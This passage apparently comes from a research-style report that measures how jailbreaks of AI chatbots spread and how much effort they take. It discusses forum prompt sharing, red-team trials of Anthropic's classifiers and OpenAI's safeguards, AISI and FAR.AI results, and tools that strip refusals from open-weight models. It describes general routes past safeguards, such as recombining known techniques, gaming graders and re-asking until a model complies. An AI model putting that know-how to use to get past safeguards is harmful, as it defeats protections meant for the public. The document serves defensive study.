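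Counts of posts reveal little about how many people use jailbreaks. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give. Roughly 36% of the adults in the study's larger sample were weekly users, so this comes to about 9% of UK adults. By comparison, Shen and colleagues found 803 accounts posting jailbreaks in a year.

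The two figures are so far apart partly because the survey defined jailbreaking very broadly. Someone who rephrased a refused question could count, whether or not it worked. One participant only wanted help with a gory scene in a book. Many of these people probably never needed a prompt from a forum. Their motives were split almost evenly between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. Ordinary users therefore seem to care more about the content than the enthusiasts Inie and colleagues interviewed.

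Changes in the number of posts about an activity are also a poor guide to changes in how often people do it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 and argue that the posts show what users find worth posting at the time. Posts about programming declined, for instance, plausibly because using ChatGPT for it had become routine. Emotional support and companionship made up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages by OpenAI's count, yet featured in at least 30% of the complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release. If jailbreak posts became rarer, people might be jailbreaking less or might no longer think it worth mentioning. Dai and colleagues also had to leave out deleted and removed posts, which could matter more for jailbreaks because moderators have more reason to remove posts about them.

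### Newer models and a much lower success rate

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with automated tools that searched Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub between January and May 2025. After merging near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts left. They wrote 71 variations of each and ran them on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

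| Where the tools found the prompt | Prompts | Share of the total | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 42.9% | 2.8% |
| Reddit | 62 | 31.3% | 2.1% |
| GitHub | 36 | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Security forums | 15 | 7.6% | 1.7% |

Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord as where jailbreaks develop before moving elsewhere. Their data can't confirm this, because they took a single snapshot and didn't track any prompt between sites. Their diagram of a jailbreak spreading between platforms is a hypothetical example. Each platform's share of the prompts also depends on how the tools searched. None of the 198 prompts came from X, although it was the main meeting place for jailbreakers in early 2023, when it was still called Twitter.

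Overall, the models produced harmful content in 2.0% of the tests, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Safeguards have probably improved since 2023, when Shen and colleagues measured 69%, but the two numbers measure different things. Shen and colleagues tested prompts much as people had posted them, and their headline figure covers large families of prompts that were the most widely shared. The 2025 average includes all 71 variations, many of which may have broken a prompt that worked.

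The measured success rate also depends on how responses are scored. Gasmi and colleagues classed 45% of responses as neither a clear refusal nor a clear success, so a slightly looser standard could have raised the success rate several times. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six methods of judging whether a jailbreak had worked. The methods differed substantially in how well they matched human judgements, even when they used the same underlying AI model.

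An attacker needs only one prompt to work on one model. In a separate analysis, Gasmi and colleagues report success rates of 11% for prompts they rated low-risk and 17% for those they rated moderate-risk. That analysis covers 22,152 tests, exactly a ninth of the 199,368 they ran in total, so these higher rates may count a prompt as successful if it worked on any of the nine models. If so, someone willing to switch between chatbots had far better odds than 2%. The totals are also consistent with the team testing all 312 prompts it had before removing duplicates, which would give extra weight to prompts that people copied often.

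Only 17% of the variations succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. In 2023, the best prompts written for ChatGPT also worked more than 90% of the time on models from Google and three other developers. If this difference is real and not a result of the scoring, jailbreaks have become more like game cracks, which each work on only one game. Neither team tested its prompts on the models of 2026, so the results don't show how many would still work on GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.

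### Whether jailbreaks are growing more complex

If safeguards keep improving, we might expect jailbreaks to become more elaborate. Shen and colleagues found that the average length of the jailbreaks people shared rose during 2023, with peaks in three months when OpenAI updated its models. These jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or parts of words), about one and a half times the length of other prompts. Longer jailbreaks were not significantly more successful, however, so some of the added text may have had no effect.

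Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), by contrast, found in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations with chatbots. From 2.2 million conversations, they sampled about 104,000 and compared them using measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. Only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference, including one in which successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer. In the one dataset with dates over a long enough period, complexity stayed about the same.

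Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users have reached a ceiling, and that developers can plan for a limited problem instead of an endless arms race. The main weakness is how they identified jailbreaks. They used software to score each message for toxicity and counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's text scored above a threshold. This rule would miss a polite request for malware and could count an exchange of insults as a jailbreak. The cleverest jailbreaks are probably among the least likely to sound toxic.

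Their evidence that chatbots became safer has a related problem. The toxicity of the models' replies fell in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. But the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version. The update may have made replies to rude users less toxic without doing much to stop people who had a good jailbreak.

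The two studies can both be right about complexity, since one measured prompts that people polished for sharing and the other mostly measured what people typed for their own use. The shared prompts matter more to a provider because most users may never write a sophisticated prompt but can paste one. Creo and colleagues acknowledge that a more advanced jailbreak from researchers could disrupt the balance they describe.

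### What happened when Reddit closed the largest forum

On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown from about 13,500 accounts in late 2023 to more than 229,000. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal use, and that members had received no warning. X had also announced new terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking to get around safety controls. Displaced users were already joining Discord servers, and some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company can shut down.

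PiunikaWeb published this on the day of the ban, so it is evidence of where people went first, not of how many stayed or gave up. Still, they went towards the kind of place where Anarchy had stayed hidden for months. A ban like this may lengthen the spread lag, because casual users lose an easy place to find jailbreaks, but it also makes new ones harder for a provider to notice. The banned forum had supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the 2023 collection, so anyone repeating that study now would find fewer, even if people were sharing just as many.

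Some of the spread no longer involves sharing prompts. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) described a subscription chatbot called Kriminal, which has a public page with five price levels and appears in Google's search results. Researchers at ThreatDown found that it resells jailbroken access to xAI's chatbot, Grok. As with a rented exploit kit, the seller keeps the method, so a service with thousands of users could add nothing to a count of prompts online. A month later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the security company Sophos had found another subscription service, Luciferus, whose sellers offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

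The existence of these services doesn't show that they cause much harm. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied AI use with a collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of cybercrime forums and chat channels. They concluded that people had overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching newcomers to hack. Beginners got little use from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and most people who adopted AI used ordinary commercial products. They also found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm. They warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats, which is a reason for caution about both subscription services.

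Forum posts are an incomplete source too, because they record what people discuss rather than the crimes they commit. Hughes and colleagues also excluded governments and serious organised crime, the groups best able to develop a jailbreak privately and with the least reason to post about it.

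## Red-team trials of hosted models

The date of a software crack doesn't show how many hours other people spent trying and failing. Red-team trials can measure that effort for AI models. A company or institute gives skilled testers a model and a fixed list of forbidden requests, then counts the hours, attempts or dollars they spend before one of them finds a universal jailbreak. If nobody finds one, the trial still shows how much effort was insufficient.

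### What counts as a break

Anthropic has published detailed trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on AI-written examples. The examples are based on a list of permitted and forbidden topics that the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

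Testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few of them could have judged whether an answer was good, so Anthropic's researchers put the same questions to a model without safety training and listed the main points of its answers. An AI grader then checked how many of those points appeared in each answer the testers obtained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced passing answers to all ten questions.

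The results depend heavily on this threshold. Nine of the 113 reports met it for more than six questions, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected points.

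Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Anthropic's reason for the goal is that making such a weapon takes many steps, and an attacker without expertise needs help with nearly all of them. The most successful tester combined several jailbreaks to get fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

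Real steps are not equally hard to jailbreak, however. In the trial, four reports succeeded on the most resistant question and more than 30 on the easiest. A partial jailbreak would be nearly as useful as a full one to an attacker who already knew how to do the best-protected steps.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the first two-month trial, and about 183 actively took part. They spent around 4,720 hours on it, as estimated from usage logs, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report seemed to contain one, but it worked because of an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

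The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a product. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points over the model without it, and the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but Anthropic tested this version mainly with computer-generated jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's borderline. The four received $55,000 in total.

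Anthropic announced the first prizes only on the third day, so the money may have affected when participants broke the safeguards. The challenge was also easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed any weakness it found.

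*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) then compared four systems, starting with the older design. The paper counted a jailbreak as serious if it passed on more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it passed on all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks among them | Real traffic blocked | Running cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
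| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system begins with a simple detector that monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes. The detector passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which keeps running costs low. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious break, which took 30 hours to find.

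Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreaks for the third system, but experts working outside the bounty did. They needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A block rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, including any that the system was right to block. These refusals are spread unevenly across users, because most people never ask about dangerous chemicals or viruses. Wrongful blocks were far more common among the advanced biology questions in Anthropic's retraining trial.

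### How to read the hours

The four universal jailbreaks of the older design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the second system took 100 hours. These figures leave out everyone who worked longer and found nothing, so a better measure is everyone's total hours divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. For the public challenge, this gives one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours.

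How many days it takes to break a safeguard depends on how many people are trying. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to put in 3,700 hours, while the 339 participants did it in a week. A popular model that attracts thousands of attackers could face the same effort within a day, so a provider needs to estimate how many people will attack before using a trial's hours to predict when the first break will happen.

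A trial in which testers find no universal jailbreak also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If testers needed 580 hours on average to find one in the final system, they would still find none in about one in twenty trials of 1,736 hours. We can therefore be fairly confident that the true average is above 580 hours for testers like these, but we can't tell from the trial whether it is 1,000 or 100,000.

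The drop in serious breaks is uncertain for the same reason. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious breaks on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none by chance. The final system is probably stronger than the older design. It is also much cheaper than the second and third systems, but the evidence that it is stronger than them is weak.

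### Expert times from the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long expert testers take to jailbreak models. It compared two leading models, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak to the first model, because a suitable method was already public. Jailbreaking the second model took more than seven hours and required a new method.

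AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* calls this a 40-fold increase. It also warns that a high compliance rate may not mean high risk, because the answers could be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. The two models are anonymous and may come from different companies, so part of the increase may reflect a difference between companies rather than improvement over time.

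The extra protection was also narrow. Xander Davies of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI suggests that topics with few harmless uses may be easier to protect. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

AISI's newer results are mostly about hacking. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

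OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, whereas two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a Claude model reduced its score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI had reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

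Comparing these hours with the seven hours for biology doesn't show that progress has stopped. Cyber safeguards have to let more through because security professionals ask many of the same questions as attackers. AISI's testers also had help that real attackers lack, including OpenAI's exact policy wording and live feedback from its classifiers. Still, experts continued to get past OpenAI's new cyber safeguards within hours, even though OpenAI estimated that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. A safeguard can therefore stop far more ordinary misuse without becoming much harder for an expert to break.

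AISI found little connection between a model's capability and how well it resists attack. In one comparison, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A provider therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because its next model is more capable.

### A price for breaking each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the durability of safeguards in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), it broke known jailbreaks into their parts and built a toolkit that automatically recombined them. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, an easier standard than Anthropic's.

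| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one covering every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

Hundreds of reliable jailbreaks worked on the two weakest models, some using parts that a person could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI argues that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found, so the large gap in the cost of jailbreaking different models mostly reflects how much each company has invested.

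A separate ranking by F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, gave a similar result. When F5 added 16 models in August, Fable 5 entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI had previously tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have had a chance to fix some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI's methods tend to find.

The two strongest models did not break at $14,000, so that figure is a lower limit on the cost of breaking them with one kind of search. It assumes an attacker who uses this toolkit and puts in little effort of their own. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and found that for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

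FAR.AI could not break GPT-5.6 Sol with anything it tried, yet AISI's experts broke the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 in every round. This may be partly because OpenAI had repaired the jailbreaks AISI reported. The bigger reason is probably that FAR.AI recombined known techniques, while AISI's experts could invent new ones and see how the safeguards responded. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost much less than $14,000, so the leaderboard is a better guide to the threat from amateurs than from specialists.

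### Old jailbreaks on new models

The easiest attack is to reuse one that somebody has already published. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and it blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025). More than a year later, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone who had kept the old prompt could therefore break the new model as soon as it was released.

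Providers can avoid this by testing each new model against earlier jailbreaks. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and found that none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks led to a qualifying exploit on its benchmark.

Anthropic's models have also become less vulnerable to old jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, which found 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. But Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, before 0DIN had finished testing it, so 11 is a minimum and some of the drop may come from the shorter test.

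Even 11 jailbreaks are enough for an attacker who knows about them. All 11 worked on the day Fable 5 came out. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, because Hall's list apparently includes jailbreaks that are not universal. The time to first break for Fable 5 was therefore either zero days or still unknown by the end of July, depending on whether non-universal jailbreaks count.

### How much refusal training contributes

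Most trials test all of a model's safeguards at once. A few results isolate the effect of individual safeguards, and they suggest that classifiers provide most of the protection against a determined attacker and refusal training provides little.

Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from their first trial and ran them with different layers switched on:

| Safeguards in place | Share of attacks that succeeded |
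|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The two classifiers then stopped about 96% of the rest. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because testers distorted their questions so much to avoid detection that the model often answered poorly.

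These prompts came from people trying to beat both layers, which makes refusal training look weaker than it would against less practised users. A second test avoids part of this problem. It used computer-generated jailbreaks, all of which worked on a model without safety training. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised this to more than 95%.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are even more lopsided. Its researchers tested the model on a hacking benchmark using the best universal jailbreak from their automated search. With the blocking systems switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of tasks, compared with its normal score of 83.6%, so its own training offered practically no resistance. It completed 10.0% with blocking switched on, and none after further repairs.

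Refusal training matters more for people who ask directly or make only a modest effort to disguise a request. In OpenAI's tests with the most severe biology prompts and no monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 99.8%. The model's refusals also leave fewer requests for the classifiers to catch.

Refusal training may be contributing more than it used to. Astra's large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber jailbreak tests came from the model layer alone. However, the test design can produce part of a gap like this, because OpenAI's fixed sets use prompts designed to beat its earlier models. More convincingly, Astra also did better against attackers that adapt during a conversation and that OpenAI had not used in training.

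OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of dangerous biology content but only 80.6% of dangerous cyber content on difficult examples that OpenAI chose. This difference fits AISI's finding that biology is usually better protected, and testers could exploit the weaker cyber monitoring.

None of these trials measures how much protection bans add, because testers have to keep going after the system blocks them. The effect could be large. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A ban after 20 attempts would cut that to 2%. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts. A provider that verified its users' identities would keep more of it.

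### Broken every time, at a rising cost

AISI's record supports pessimism. By the time of its trends report, the institute had evaluated more than 30 models and had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Its more recent work found them in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 too. Even when safeguards held, the result depended on who was testing. Anthropic's third system survived its bounty, but experts outside the bounty broke it. OpenAI thinks any model will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them hard to find.

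An optimist can accept all of this and still argue that jailbreaking has become much harder. In 2023, anyone could copy a prompt from a forum and have it work nearly every time. By 2025, biology safeguards that had taken 10 minutes to break could take a specialist most of a working day. By 2026, Anthropic had a system that blocked one ordinary request in 2,000, and attackers found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,736 hours of trying. Anthropic's final system also cost about a fortieth as much to run as its second one, so cost is no longer much of a reason for other companies to go without one.

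The results for GPT-6 Astra give the optimists some further support. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, whereas the same kind of testing on GPT-5.6 had found problems that OpenAI had to fix before launch. However, the criteria had changed. A jailbreak of Astra had to get past OpenAI's policies while preserving the model's abilities, but for GPT-5.6 the first requirement was simply harmful output on several examples. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write exploits, and the company put repairs in place.

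The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The test used ordinary requests rather than attacks, so it measures which requests OpenAI chose to block more than how well the safeguards resist attack.

The two cases conflict less than they appear to, because they fit different goals. One break is enough to fail if the goal is that nobody ever gets dangerous help from a model, and every provider has failed by that standard or probably will. But breaking safeguards now takes an expert hours or days instead of minutes, which is valuable if the goal is to keep most people out while a model is ahead of its freely available rivals. It would be more valuable if every provider matched it, because an attacker who fails with Fable 5 can switch to Grok 4.5.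 Attackers can also avoid the best safeguards by using models they can download.

### What the testers can't show

Trials are small compared with the threat they are meant to represent. The 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final system are less than one person would work in a normal year. In the first trial, Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour, and most participants earned little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues accept that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. People who could find a universal jailbreak may have had better-paid work, and an intelligence agency would not need a reward to look for one.

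Companies also choose the questions, set the pass mark and judge the results. Anthropic had good reasons for ruling that only one of the four successful entries in its public challenge was universal, but a different judge could have counted two. Most of its trials used a fixed list of questions in a chat window, so they are less informative about agents that work for hours with many tools and can be attacked over hundreds of steps.

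Other features of the trials make breaking a model easier than it would be in practice. Testers get feedback on their answers, and some can see how the safeguards reach a decision. These advantages may offset or even outweigh the shortage of testers, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

Human hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a safeguard is to break. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer does most of the searching, a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours could take an amateur a week, or take someone with the right software a few minutes to set up.

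Money or computing time would be a better measure, and providers have begun to report them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million, at least 50 times the $14,000 limit in FAR.AI's test. AISI's experts later still found jailbreaks in hours, so a large computing budget didn't guarantee that OpenAI would find them first.

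Estimates of the effort needed to break a model's safeguards also go out of date. OpenAI reports that its newer automated attackers find more with the same amount of computing, and outside attackers can expect similar gains. To tell whether its safeguards are getting stronger, a provider would need to run the latest attacks on its older models as well as its new ones. Otherwise, a drop in the effort needed could mean either that the safeguards got worse or that the attackers got better.

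## Experiments and download counts on open-weight models

The classifiers that testers spent so many hours trying to bypass don't come with a downloaded model, so its refusal training is the only safeguard left. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model.

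A downloaded model is therefore the closest match to cracked software, since an attacker can work on all of it unobserved and publish an altered copy that the developer can't patch. In some ways the model is easier to attack. Denuvo's crackers mostly had to work through one game at a time, while the same few methods remove refusals from many models. Release groups also have to hide from the police, but many model developers allow anyone to change and republish their models. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

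Altering a model usually succeeds less completely than cracking a game, though. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. Some of the remaining 20% were nonsensical answers or errors, which Sokhansanj counted as refusals.

### How soon altered copies appear

In 2024, one team stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. Removing refusals still took some expertise until late 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it can take just a few minutes. The head of one AI security company said that a $400 laptop was enough, which can only be true of small models.

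The tool immediately increased the supply of altered models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked these models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. People published about 89 new ones a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month afterwards. One account altered models from 72 different families in 79 days. Shortly before this increase, Sokhansanj had noticed growth slowing and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. The tool, a general method, upset that trend, much as the hypervisor bypass did for Denuvo.

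The time from a model's release to its first altered copy is harder to establish. Sokhansanj found that jumps in the number of altered models seemed to follow major releases, but did not measure the delay. For one important model, GLM-5.3, the delay was at most about six weeks. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and planned to hold back the parameters for about two weeks of security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. By early October, Hugging Face had taken down an altered version that its maker advertised for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). The first altered copy may have appeared within days of the release, since a takedown comes some time after an upload.

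### Counting copies and downloads

Estimates of how many altered models exist depend on what the researchers counted. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 1,218 models they knew to be unrestricted and used machine learning to find others with similar origins. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs both searched for keywords, and 10a Labs then had an AI model sort its results.

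| Source | Period | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to March 2025 | Unrestricted models, including some that never had safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | To September 2025 | Model pages with keywords that suggest altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Repackaged copies of altered models | 8,164 |
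| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with tags that indicate removed safeguards | Over 6,500 |

These figures don't form a trend, because each source used different criteria for which models to count. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", which would also match models built for storytelling. Nobody at 10a Labs checked the AI's sorting against human judgement. A better sign of growth is that Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one popular method in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU.

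The download figures need even more care. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. But seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are the original developers' releases, including early models from the French company Mistral. Nobody had to remove safeguards from those seven, which account for about 73 million downloads, or 40% of the total.

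Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across all the altered models, though figures were missing for about a tenth of them. That is only slightly more than the total for one popular standard model from Alibaba's Qwen series, which had 38.4 million downloads at the time.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who runs it on a new rented server each day may download it each day, and people who get the file from a friend aren't counted. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, so researchers can't correct for either problem.

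### What people do with them

Makers' descriptions give some idea of what the models are for. Lin and colleagues found that 3,446 of the models they studied were advertised for sexual or other adult role-play, while 413, or fewer than 4%, were advertised for offensive hacking. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications built on unrestricted models and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, again using AI without human checks. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. For instance, police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack, and security researchers might use one to test their own systems.

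Descriptions and downloads don't show what people typed. The developer of an open-weight model can't see requests made on a private computer either, so most accounts of use are anecdotes. WYSU's examples include people who made pornography, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives, and a forum member who recommended the removal tool to somebody planning scam calls.

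There is even less evidence of harm. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the model's parameters. This is mildly reassuring, but an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with its developer, and investigators may never learn which model wrote the code.

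A download also doesn't show that the user needed the alteration. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed on Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this contrast, but AISI had a similar experience with other open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times. An old public jailbreak also works on that model, so many people who download an altered version may be saving themselves a little trouble rather than gaining a new ability.

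### A scene without secrecy

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that alter models and 1,011 that repackage them, usually by compressing them to run on an ordinary computer. Only 24% of the accounts that alter models also repackage them. This division of labor resembles the one between crackers and couriers, but the two communities have almost opposite rules about credit.

A release group loses standing if it puts out a duplicate, but repeat copies of an altered model are useful because they suit different hardware, and each altered model has an average of 2.4 of them. The busiest repackager takes requests from the public and has a discussion page with about 3,000 threads, whereas release groups would prefer the public not to see their work. Money is also less taboo among people who alter models. One commercial AI service commissioned an unrestricted model from a well-known producer,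 and volunteers then made 73 copies of it.

Public recognition can't be much of a reward for most of these people, since the models in Lin and colleagues' study averaged seven "likes" each. Some have political reasons. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool, told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models from everyone except the powerful would "lock in power structures forever".

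Repackaging is also concentrated in a few accounts, whereas researchers did not find such a centre in the warez scene. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, about 11% of the total. 10a Labs argues that such removals barely affect availability because other people hold copies, but it didn't count how many of the 936 survived elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms.

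Removing a central account could still make altered models less convenient, and convenience seems to matter a great deal. The number of new applications using unrestricted models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. Most of that rise came before the removal tool was available and coincided with the growth of a service that lets developers install a model with one command. How long an altered model takes to spread may therefore depend less on who removes the refusals than on who makes the result easy to install.

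### Refusals that resist alteration

If a developer can't repair a model after release, its safeguards have to survive whatever people do to the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes a training method that simulates attempts to remove the safeguards and adjusts the model to resist them. The paper applies the method to refusals and to restricting knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and reports that it was the first to withstand the paper's full set of attacks.

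Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that defence and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes in how they ran an attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in the original tests. They warned that developers can easily overestimate a safeguard by testing it against too narrow a range of attacks. The developer of an open-weight model has to get the test right before release because, unlike the provider of a hosted model, it can't fix the safeguard in copies people have already downloaded.

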